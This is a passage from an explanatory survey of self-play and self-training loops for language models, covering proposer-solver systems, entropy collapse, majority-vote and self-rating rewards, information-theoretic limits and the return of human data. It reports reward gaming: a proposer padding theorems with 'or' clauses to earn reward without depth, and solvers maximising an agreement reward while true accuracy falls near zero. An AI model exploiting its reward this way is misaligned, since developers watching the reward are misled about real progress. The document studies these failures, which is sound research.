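Without the Guide, the proposer wrote many more theorems that the solver could learn to prove, yet the solver proved fewer of the original theorems. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of the new theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10 per cent of the originals. The new theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver needs to prove only one part of an "or" statement, so the proposer could probably make a theorem more awkward without making it deeper.

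In one example, both versions started from the same unsolved theorem about the lengths of sides. By round 195, the version with the Guide had written a related theorem that assumed the sides were in order of length, an assumption needed for a proof by cases. The version without the Guide had produced a convoluted series of "or" clauses.

The Guide's rubric penalises "or" conclusions, so their absence from the full method is not strong evidence that its theorems were more useful. The number of original theorems solved is a better test. The full method was ahead throughout training, but its estimated final advantage is only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full method's curve to random halves of the data, its estimated final value typically varied by 1.1 points. If the other curve is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about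 as large as the difference.

Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems made a larger difference. Without them, it still wrote many problems that were difficult for the solver, but practising on those problems did not help the solver prove the original theorems. This weakens the claim that such a loop can run on its own, because the target theorems came mainly from mathematics that people had written.

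An untrained proposer doesn't learn bad habits, but the solver soon masters the kinds of theorem the proposer writes. Fewer of the theorems are then useful practice, until the method is little different from ordinary reinforcement learning. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer added only 1.4 points, which seems to conflict with this. But Absolute Zero's proposer changed even when it wasn't trained to propose, because it shared a model with the solver. The disadvantage of a fixed proposer may also become clear only in longer runs.

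After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each unsolved theorem and trained on its successes, and a theorem counted as solved if any attempt had worked. The result is good evidence that a long run can extend what a small model can prove, but not that the small model would do better on new theorems.

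Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unsolved after 4 million attempts. The full method solved almost 10 per cent of them within 8 million attempts. Some of this advantage may come from the extra attempts, and from counting only theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to solve. As the solver got closer to proving a theorem, it also trained more often on the simpler theorems written for it. This could mean that the simpler theorems were useful stepping stones, or that the solver was improving in general.

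### When every attempt is the same

The loop also depends on the solver making varied attempts. Reinforcement learning often reduces this variety, which is measured by entropy, because each success makes the model more likely to repeat the same approach. If entropy collapses, the model gives almost the same response every time.

Suppose a solver has an even chance of proving a theorem and makes eight independent attempts. The chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 2 × (½)⁸, or less than 1 per cent. If the attempts are nearly identical, however, they will almost always succeed or fail together, giving a solve rate of 0 or 1. The proposer receives no reward in either case, so the reward no longer distinguishes better tasks from worse ones.

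Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they changed only the solver's training method. They switched to CISPO, which, like many current methods for language models, compares each attempt with the average for its group. They chose it because an earlier study had found that it eventually reached higher scores than similar methods. But the solver's entropy fell rapidly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The solver ended up solving essentially the same share of theorems as it did with CISPO and no proposer.

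Entropy stayed stable with the original method, which trained only on correct proofs of harder theorems. The new theorems seem to have helped, since entropy fell when the same method trained on the original theorems alone. The proposer and solver can therefore support each other, because the solver's varied attempts show which tasks are useful, and the proposer's new tasks help keep those attempts varied.

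Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could work with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they did not test either. The same kinds of regularisation help self-play in Stratego. The risk may be greater when a majority vote decides which answer counts as correct, since that directly rewards agreement. In *JURY-RL* (2026), models trained this way quickly settled on a single dominant answer to each problem.

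### New wording, old skills

Tasks can also lose variety even when their wording stays varied. One question might describe ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs between them and ask how many there are of each. Another might ask the same about ten motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. Both require solving the same equations, x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in R-Zero's penalty for repetition. The penalty compares the wording of questions, so it misses differently worded questions that need the same skill. It also compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to themes from earlier rounds without losing any reward. As training continued, the penalty fell even though the share of new questions that GPT-4o classified as equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71 to 84 per cent.

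R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to where it began. The majority answers became less accurate with each round, which probably contributed to the decline. However, Huang and colleagues found no single level of accuracy at which performance started to fall. Their smallest model began to decline when about 71 per cent of the answers were right, while the model with 4 billion parameters was still improving at 49 per cent. Larger models may be less affected by errors, but Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety is another cause.

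R-Diverse makes three changes to R-Zero:

- **Comparing skills.** A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, replacing details such as "apples" with general variables. Another model converts the programs into lists of numbers, so that similar solutions have similar numbers.
- **Remembering earlier rounds.** The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any single earlier question, or too close on average to all of them.
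- **Repeating old questions.** About 30 per cent of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, to help it retain what it has learned.

With these changes, the same model improved for all five rounds and reached a score of 52.6. The share of repeated questions fell from 59 to 53 per cent. Removing the memory of earlier rounds, including the repeated questions, lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it to 50.5.

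Like the pool of past opponents in games, the memory discourages training from returning to earlier behaviour. But the proposer mainly has to avoid old questions, whereas a learner in a game practises against old versions of itself.

R-Diverse still uses majority votes as answers, so its steady gains support the view that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline. But five rounds is a short test, and more than half of the new questions still repeated earlier ones. Li and colleagues note that comparing questions through programs suits reasoning tasks but may not work in areas that are hard to express as code. For example, it would be difficult to write a program that shows whether two requests for advice require the same skill.

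## What a loop can learn when the model grades itself

When no rule or program can tell which answer is right, the reward has to come from the model itself. Training on that reward can still raise accuracy, because models often produce a right answer without reliably choosing it. But the gains depend on the model judging answers better than it writes them, and that advantage can disappear within a few rounds of training.

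### Three substitutes for a winner

Developers have used three kinds of signal in place of a win:

- **Majority vote.** As in R-Zero, the most common of several answers counts as correct. In a softer version, the self-consistency reward, each answer earns the share of attempts that agree with it.
- **The model's own rating.** The model reads an answer and scores it out of ten, labels it right or wrong, or picks the better of two.
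- **Confidence.** Training rewards the answers to which the model gives the highest probability.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. In ten tries, a model answers 15 six times, 12 three times and 10 once. A majority vote gives each 15 a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The average reward is 0.6, so 15 scores 0.4 above average and the right answer, 12, scores 0.6 below. The self-consistency reward gives 0.6 to 15, 0.3 to 12 and 0.1 to 10, so it also favours 15.

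If training follows the multiplicative-weights rule with a step size of 1, each round multiplies the probability of the winning answer by about 2.72, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1.

| Rounds of voting | Answers 15 (wrong) | Answers 12 (right) | Answers 10 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.97 while accuracy on this question falls from 30 to 2 per cent, so anyone who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

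Voting can still help overall. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 70 of them, the model gives the right answer six times in ten. On the other 30, as in the example, it gives the right answer three times in ten and its favourite answer is wrong. Its accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 per cent. If voting continues until the model always gives its favourite answer, accuracy rises to 70 per cent. But at the start, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer to about 99 per cent of the questions. At the end, ten tries produce one for only 70 per cent, because the model has lost the right answers it used to give occasionally to the other 30 questions.

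### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's own ratings can help it. The model writes many answers, rates them and keeps the ones it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is

gap = average score of the kept answers − average score of all the answers.

For right-or-wrong questions, the gap follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that pass the model's check, and b the share of wrong answers that pass. Then pa/(pa + (1 − p)b) of the kept answers are right, and subtracting p gives

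gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 40 per cent of answers are right, and the check passes 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, then 57 per cent of the kept answers are right, a gap of 17 points over the full set. The gap is zero if the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, or if the answers are all right or all wrong.

In the next step, the model trains to imitate the answers it kept. If imitation costs it at most ε in average score, then

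new score ≥ old score + gap − ε.

With perfect imitation, the improvement in each round equals the gap, so progress stops when the gap closes.

Training tends to close the gap between a and b. Suppose the check in the example always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one round of perfect imitation, the model writes only answers that pass, so a and b are both 100 per cent. The gap is then zero, and accuracy stops at 57 per cent. If the verdicts vary between readings, the process takes longer, but each round still removes the errors that the check catches most easily and leaves the ones it usually accepts. The gap could reopen only if the model became better at judging answers.

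Song and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on school maths problems. The updated model rated the answers in each new round, so the gap would have reflected any improvement in its judgement. The gap still fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it closed after one round under a simpler rating method that used only the probability of the label "Correct". Two of the models gained more in the first round than their gap predicted, but only because they had learned to write answers in the required format.

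Checking is also not always easier than answering. A 72-billion-parameter model answered 41 per cent of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own ratings added less than half a percentage point. The model needed the same fact to recognise the right answer as to produce it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9 per cent to about 26 per cent. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing on these puzzles, even though checking a sudoku grid takes only simple rules.

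### Sharpening answers the model already has

Researchers describe this kind of self-improvement as sharpening: training concentrates probability on answers that the model already produces and favours. The confidence reward shows this most clearly. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability, and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to the old one. The best new policy is then

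new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β).

If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The model in the example answers 15 in 60 per cent of tries at first, 78 per cent after one round and 94 per cent after two. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, so sharpening alone cannot produce an answer the model could not already give.

In *Progress or Regress?* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Li and Liu reported evidence of sharpening. They trained three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the models' own answers for up to five rounds. The tasks were common-sense questions, two sets of maths problems and programming. In some runs the models learned to imitate their right answers, in others they learned to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and in the rest they alternated between the two methods. Accuracy generally rose but tended to level off or slip after four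 or five rounds. One model, Mistral-7B, gained 11 points on school maths and reached 73 per cent.

Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that later versions of Mistral-7B solved and the first version had failed, and let the first version try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. Training had therefore mostly made the model choose right answers it could already produce. This evidence is weaker for the common-sense questions, because they are multiple choice and 64 guesses would usually include the right option.

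The answers also became less varied as training went on. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem and compared their wording, their meaning and, for school maths, the equations they used. Variety fell on all three measures, among both right and wrong answers.

Models trained on school maths were also tested on harder algebra problems. Two of the three training methods made the models worse at these. Learning only from preferences raised the overall score, but the gains came from the easier problems, and the gap between scores on easy and hard problems grew.

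The datasets supplied the correct answers in this loop, so the model did not grade itself. Wrong votes therefore cannot explain the loss of variety, and repeatedly training a model on its own correct solutions seems to be enough to cause it. Song and colleagues found the same trade-off when models rated their own answers. Their models became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries but less likely to solve it within many.

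### Filtering tasks or changing the reward

Many attempts to prevent collapse adjust the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues argue that it matters more which tasks enter training. They tested the effects of reward and task selection separately, using one model with 4 billion parameters as both proposer and solver. The solver had to predict the output of a short Python program, one of the tasks used in Absolute Zero.

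The filter, similar to Absolute Zero's, admitted only programs that ran without errors and printed the same output on two runs. Without the filter, any response in a readable format entered the training pool.

The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreement, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, where s was the solve rate over eight attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it matched Python's output in some runs, or the output the proposer had claimed in others.

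Python programs can behave unpredictably, so Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language. It has 15 operations, and every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
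| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, a solver that never learned the true outputs performed almost as well as one that had, as long as the filter was on. Every Python run without the filter collapsed in one of two ways.

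Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own attempts learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, the agreement reward was close to its maximum of 1 while true accuracy was close to zero. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all earn the same reward, so the reward does not push the solver away from a wrong answer.

Solvers rewarded for giving the true output failed because many of the tasks had no stable answer. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary ordering, how decimals were displayed or other side effects. In the small language, where these effects cannot occur and every task has a definite answer, the same reward prevented collapse, although the solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. This result limits the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a filter.

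The filter is also an outside check, because it uses Python to determine which programs have a definite output. It does not give the solver that output, but it probably makes agreement among the solver's attempts a more reliable sign of a correct answer, because attempts that trace a program correctly must reach the same answer, while mistaken ones can differ. The successful runs are therefore not evidence that a model can grade itself on essays or advice, where no program could provide such a filter.

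### When a truthful proposer made things worse

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this counterintuitive result the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs. The solver's attempts at such programs easily converge on one answer, so it reaches full agreement sooner. The proposer's knowledge does not correct the solver, because the solver's reward never uses the true output.

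The explanation is less certain than the observation. Pu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which would suggest that clean programs slow the collapse. The evidence for the difference in speed is two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the run with the truthful proposer finished 20 points higher than the other. With the filter on, the truthful proposer did no harm in either setting.

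### How much a filter can leak

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of failed programs through the filter, in a setup where neither reward used true outputs. Admitting 5 per cent of them lowered test accuracy only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent, but on the training tasks, the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when 20 per cent of failed programs were admitted, but 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent were.

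An average that also included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level at the 40 per cent leak, so it would have hidden the collapse on the task the model was practising.

In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. After 500 steps, accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a filter that stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak lowered accuracy much more than the same leak from the start, though some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

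With a strict filter, learning levelled off instead of collapsing. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. In the run that used true outputs throughout, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, learned more slowly while it practised on old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440.

### Measuring what is left to learn

If a loop runs out of useful material, it would help to detect this before accuracy falls. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* proposes comparing each round's data with the last. A small language model first trains on the previous round's questions and answers. The learnable information gain is then

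gain = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the previous round.

A gain near zero means the new data are no harder to predict than the old, so they probably contain little new information.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* applied this to 15 rounds of R-Zero. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4.

| Round | Accuracy | Solved in at least one of eight tries | Different correct methods per problem |
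|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

In all six self-training methods tested, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3 per cent, within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time. A falling gain is a useful warning, but the gain measures novelty rather than value. Random text, for example, would produce a large gain because it is hard to predict.

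Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to separate useful structure from randomness. They consider every model P that can run within a fixed computing budget and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log(1/P(X)),

where X is the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever P fails to predict. The length of the best P measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract, which they call epiplexity. A page of random digits has almost none, because no model can predict it. A page of identical digits also has almost none, because a very short model predicts it perfectly. Working computer code has much more. In practice, researchers can estimate epiplexity by adding up how much worse a network predicts each piece of data when it first meets it than at the end of training.

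In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to the three kinds of programming task from Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure. Tasks that required the solver to write a program contained much more of this structure than tasks that required an input or output. As the solver grew larger, the amount of structure it could extract first rose and then fell, perhaps because the largest solvers memorised the data instead of finding patterns.

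In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tracked the measure through repeated self-play. It fluctuated sharply and did not rise steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. They argue that lasting improvement requires learnable information to increase from round to round. These small experiments are consistent with that view but do not establish it. They acknowledge that the measure is new, that few others have validated it, and that learnable structure may not help with a particular task.

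### Can a closed loop gain information?

A more general argument says that no choice of reward or filter inside a closed loop can create knowledge. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a formal version. Let X be some fact about the world, Zₜ the model after t rounds, and Dₜ the data it writes. The next model depends only on the current one, the data and chance:

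X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁.

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ),

where I(X; Z) is the amount that knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If a model has no information about which of two unfamiliar towns is larger, it cannot find out by questioning itself. Imperfect training usually loses some information, so the total tends to shrink.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that nothing in a closed loop steers the model toward improvement. A model that perfectly imitates its own output stays the same. If training does change it, the change could be good, bad or neutral, and a rising score from its own judge may only mean that the model agrees with itself more. Their objection is to the closed loop rather than to the absence of people, since a system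 that runs experiments or submits proofs to a checker can still find out that it is wrong.

The simplest form of the loop, in which a model trains on its own text, can lower the model's scores. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two open models write a billion tokens, or pieces of words, and then train on them, for three rounds. The average score over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the one with 13 billion. In a single-round test, selecting text by how predictable it was to the model did not help. The declines are small, and the models never judged whether an answer was right, so the experiment provides little evidence about voting or self-rating.

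The inequality is correct, but it limits less than it seems to. The rules of chess already determine the result of perfect play, and a player with unlimited computing power could work it out from the rules alone. The inequality therefore places no useful limit on how well a real player can learn to play. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by standard information theory, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since a short description of the rules and the training method determines everything apart from chance. Yet it became superhuman, because computation turned knowledge that was only implicit in the rules into something a player with limited computing power could use.

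A model can also score better while losing information. In the voting example with 100 questions, the model lost every right answer it had given only occasionally, yet its accuracy rose from 51 to 70 per cent. Zenil and colleagues accept that although conservation of information sets a ceiling, a finite learner may be able to use more of what it already has.

The theorem in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* does not apply to AlphaZero, because it excludes loops with a fixed verifier that is independent of the current model. The rules of chess are such a verifier, since they give the correct result however mistaken the player becomes. A language model that grades itself has no such verifier. It may still have plenty of implicit knowledge to draw out, but it can do so only as far as its judgement is sound.

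### Feedback, coverage and an isolated group

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, defends closed loops in principle. He argues that a closed system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback.** The reward inside the system must keep matching what an outside observer wants.
- **Coverage.** The system must keep producing a wide enough range of experience.
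- **Scale.** It must have enough computing power and memory.

The feedback condition is the hardest to meet in language. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that earns a low reward, but it cannot fix a faulty reward. Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback for a closed system. Coverage is a separate problem, because even a perfect judge cannot reward a good answer that the model never tries. KataGo had perfect feedback about who won but rarely encountered large rings of stones in self-play. Majority voting can cause both problems, since it rewards common errors and then removes the alternatives.

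Schaul illustrates the possibility with a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote. The system proposes intermediate theorems, attempts proofs and earns a point each time Lean accepts a new proof of a theorem on a fixed list. It could keep extending what it can prove without new data. He notes that the example avoids most of the feedback problem, because Lean's judgments cannot drift. For language in general, he suggests many narrow games, each with its own scoring rule, instead of one universal judge. Someone or something would still have to decide which games were worth playing.

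He also asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers talking among themselves for thousands of years. They might produce great wisdom, but the outcome could also be worse. The online essay *Self-Play By Analogy* observes that an isolated group who played a simple game for long enough would probably find the same good strategies as everyone else. The group's language, however, would develop into a dialect. If its members debated politics, they would probably become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, partly because they would keep hearing the same few arguments.

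The polarised group resembles the model that answers 15 more often after every vote, but an analogy with people cannot show how quickly a language model would drift. GPT-3.5's English, for example, stayed understandable through ten rounds of negotiating with itself. An isolated group can also still make progress in subjects where members can check each other's reasoning step by step. Mathematicians cut off from everyone else could prove new theorems, though they could not learn about outside events such as the result of an election.

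### Training on programs that a model invented

Pretrained language models are a poor test of whether a loop can create useful structure, because any improvement might come from knowledge already in the model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with two networks that have random weights.

The generator writes programs in a tiny language that can, in principle, express any computation. A simulated machine runs each program and outputs a string of bytes. The learner then trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

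Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator by comparing the direction in which a new sequence would change the learner's weights with the direction in which the weights have moved over roughly the latter half of training so far. The highest rewards go to sequences that extend something the learner has already begun to learn. A sequence it has mastered causes almost no change, and noise causes changes that do not line up with its past progress. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because random bytes are difficult but teach nothing.

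They then measured how well the learner predicted natural data that it had never trained on, including text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its prediction error, L, fell with the amount of computing, C, approximately as

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E, A and α are constants for each kind of data. Improvement was much slower when the programs were random instead of coming from the generator, so access to every possible program was not enough. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for powers of three by round 512. A sample of 164 million random programs contained neither.

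The generator's later programs were also more useful than its early ones. New learners trained on equal amounts of data predicted text, sound and images better when that data included programs from later in the generator's training. The main learner could also do some tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples alone with almost 100 per cent accuracy.

This is strong evidence that a loop without outside data can do more than rearrange what a model already knows, since these models started with no knowledge. But the machine determined each correct byte, just as the rules of chess determine the winner, so the learner did not grade itself.

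The result also depended partly on human choices. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and they used prediction error on web text and DNA to select settings such as the learning rate. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in models as large as modern language models. Training on artificial grammars designed by people worked better on text and code.

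Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, from contingent information, such as the words of a particular language or the facts of history. Computation can generate more universal structure, but contingent information has to come from the world. Even unlimited self-play of this kind would therefore leave a prediction error that only real data could remove.

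## Bringing human judgement and outside data back into the loop

If self-play needs some information from the outside world, a developer can add it while self-play continues. Different kinds of outside input supply different information.

| Outside input | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Games against people | How well a policy copes with human play |
| Human-written examples | Which questions are worth practising, often with answers |
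| Documents | Facts and topics the model might not produce by itself |
| Human ratings | Which of several answers people prefer |
| Tests, proof checkers and experiments | Whether an attempt works |

An input that supplies one of these may not supply the others. A proof checker, for example, can show that a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is worth proving.

### Tron robots and their human opponents

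Tron is a video game in which two motorcycles leave solid walls behind them, and a player who hits a wall loses. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology* (1997), Funes, Sklar and colleagues describe early attempts to breed robot players by self-play. Many runs got stuck in what they call "live and let live", where both robots wound themselves into tight spirals, as far apart as possible, and neither learned to attack.

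They then put the game online. Each robot was a short program that read the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and decided whether to turn. Every generation had three steps:

1. A background process bred 1,000 programs by playing them against 25 other robots, including the 15 that had done best against people.
2. The ten best newcomers joined 90 established robots, and all 100 played visitors to the website.
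3. Once every robot had played enough games, the ten with the worst results against people dropped out.

Some robots happened to meet stronger visitors, so a plain win rate would have been unfair. The score instead compared each visitor's results against the robot with that visitor's usual results:

score = Σ (share of games lost to this robot − share of all games lost) × (1 − e^(−n/10)),

where the sum covers every person the robot has met and n is the number of games that person has played. Someone who has played 50 games, losing 30 per cent overall but 60 per cent to this robot, adds 0.30 to its score. Someone with the same percentages after ten games adds only 0.19.

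In the first two months, visitors played 22,494 games and the robots' win rate rose from about 28 to 35 per cent. This understates the improvement, because people were learning too. When only each person's first ten games are counted, the robots' win rate rose from around 40 to nearly 64 per cent. According to Funes's *Evolution as Learning*, the whole system began worse than 70 per cent of human players and later reached the top 5 per cent. *Human-Machine Coevolution*, also by Funes, puts its eventual level at the top 3 per cent.

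Human games were scarce, however. The background process played about 25,000 games an hour, more than people had played in two months. Individual players could also skew the results, as when one persistent visitor caused most of a dip in the robots' win rate.

How the system used human results also mattered. Funes reports in *New Fitness Measure for the Main Population* that selection stopped helping between about game 148,000 and game 220,000. Some robots had very high scores without being especially good, probably because the score was a sum that kept growing as they played more people. Progress resumed when Funes replaced the sum with a rating that estimated each player's strength from all the results together.

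### What the robots reached without people

To find out whether human opponents had been necessary, Funes also bred robots only against each other. He then let people play the champions of ten generations, chosen to cover a wide range of results against a fixed set of robots. These are five of the ten, from his *Test Against Humans*.

| Champion of generation | Wins against the fixed set of robots | Share of rated robots it outranked in play against people |
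|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 387 | 47% | 80.6% |
| 416 | 76% | 40.7% |
| 410 | 79% | 80.3% |
| 535 | 97% | 77.2% |

Each of these robots was the best of its generation, so self-play results did not show that one was hopeless against people and another was good. Later champions were not reliably better. After about 100 generations, the population kept switching strategies without improving.

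In *Adapting to the Real Problem*, Funes concludes that self-play alone would have stalled and that selection by people brought the system to expert level. If the strength ratings of the full system and the self-play champions are comparable, the results support a slightly narrower claim, that self-play could produce robots as strong as the full system but only games against people could identify them. The full system had reached about 0 on Funes's strength scale, and six of the ten self-play champions scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

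### A few human examples in every round

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero, the maths system whose scores fell after a few rounds. The proposer receives between zero and five human examples, chosen at random, before it writes a practice question. The solver then practises on human-written and machine-written questions of middling difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

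The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web. One version of R-Few uses 1 per cent of them (about 2,300) and another uses 5 per cent (about 11,600). A separate model, General-Reasoner, was trained on all of them. The table gives average scores on nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
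|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model slightly outscored General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human data, but the smaller one stayed 3.6 points behind. Small differences in these averages are not very reliable. More than 40 per cent of the larger model's gain from using 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent came from one benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

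The human examples also seem to have kept the questions varied. R-Zero's score for varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. R-Few's questions stayed steady in both length and variety.

Yu and colleagues did not compare R-Few with a model trained only on the same few thousand human examples, so some of its advantage over R-Zero may come from training on good questions rather than from stabilizing the self-play loop. The solver trained for only 100 steps, and Yu and colleagues describe R-Few as delaying R-Zero's plateau rather than removing it.

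Human questions from one subject usually helped the model most in that subject, although maths questions helped in many subjects. A developer can therefore guide what the model learns by choosing which examples to include, but a poorly chosen set would misdirect the training.

### Questions drawn from documents

Human examples show a model what good questions look like. Documents can also give it facts it does not know. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, which gives the proposer an advantage even though the same model plays both roles.

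The collection held 20,000 documents on maths and general subjects. Nobody had written questions or labelled answers for them. Training ran for 640 rounds and raised the average score of all four models tested.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters | 20.5 | 32.4 |

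Both the proposer and the solver improved. A solver saved at round 200 answered 55 per cent of the questions from that round's proposer, but only 35 per cent of those from later proposers. Later solvers answered up to 85 per cent of the round-200 proposer's questions.

Liu, Jin and colleagues report that without documents the model improved less and the proposer stopped finding suitable challenges. In R-Few's comparison on the same nine benchmarks, SPICE averaged 51.4 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 55.4 with the larger one, 3.2 and 1.7 points above R-Zero. These differences can't be attributed to the documents alone, because R-Zero also takes its answers from majority votes and the SPICE scores came from a different set of experiments.

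A document doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the model might misread it. The reward gives some protection against wrong answers because it peaks at 1 when half of the solver's attempts match the proposer's answer and falls to 0.04 when none do. But if the solver makes the same mistake as the proposer half the time, the wrong answer gets the full reward.

### Real bugs and hard targets

Practice may stop being useful even when every answer is reliably checked. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to insert bugs into working programs and then repair them. Automatic tests confirmed that each bug broke the program and that each repair fixed it. The model received the highest reward for inserting bugs that it could repair some of the time.

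As training continued, the proposer's bugs became harder but less realistic. The tests could not check whether a person would make such mistakes. The solver got better at repairing the proposer's bugs, but its success on bugs made by people rose at first and then fell.

The remedy was a pool of 900 reference bugs. Some came from people, some from language models, and some from people who had edited a model's faulty code. The method used the pool in two ways:

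- **Practice.** The solver sometimes repaired a reference bug in place of a new one.
- **Similarity.** The proposer earned a bonus if its change to the program resembled the reference bugs more closely than its recent changes had. A separate model measured the resemblance.

The model had 7 billion parameters, and the final test used 127 programs, each with four bugs from different sources. The scores are the average share of bugs repaired.

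| Training | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs for practice | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the similarity bonus | 30.9% |
| Both | 36.1% |

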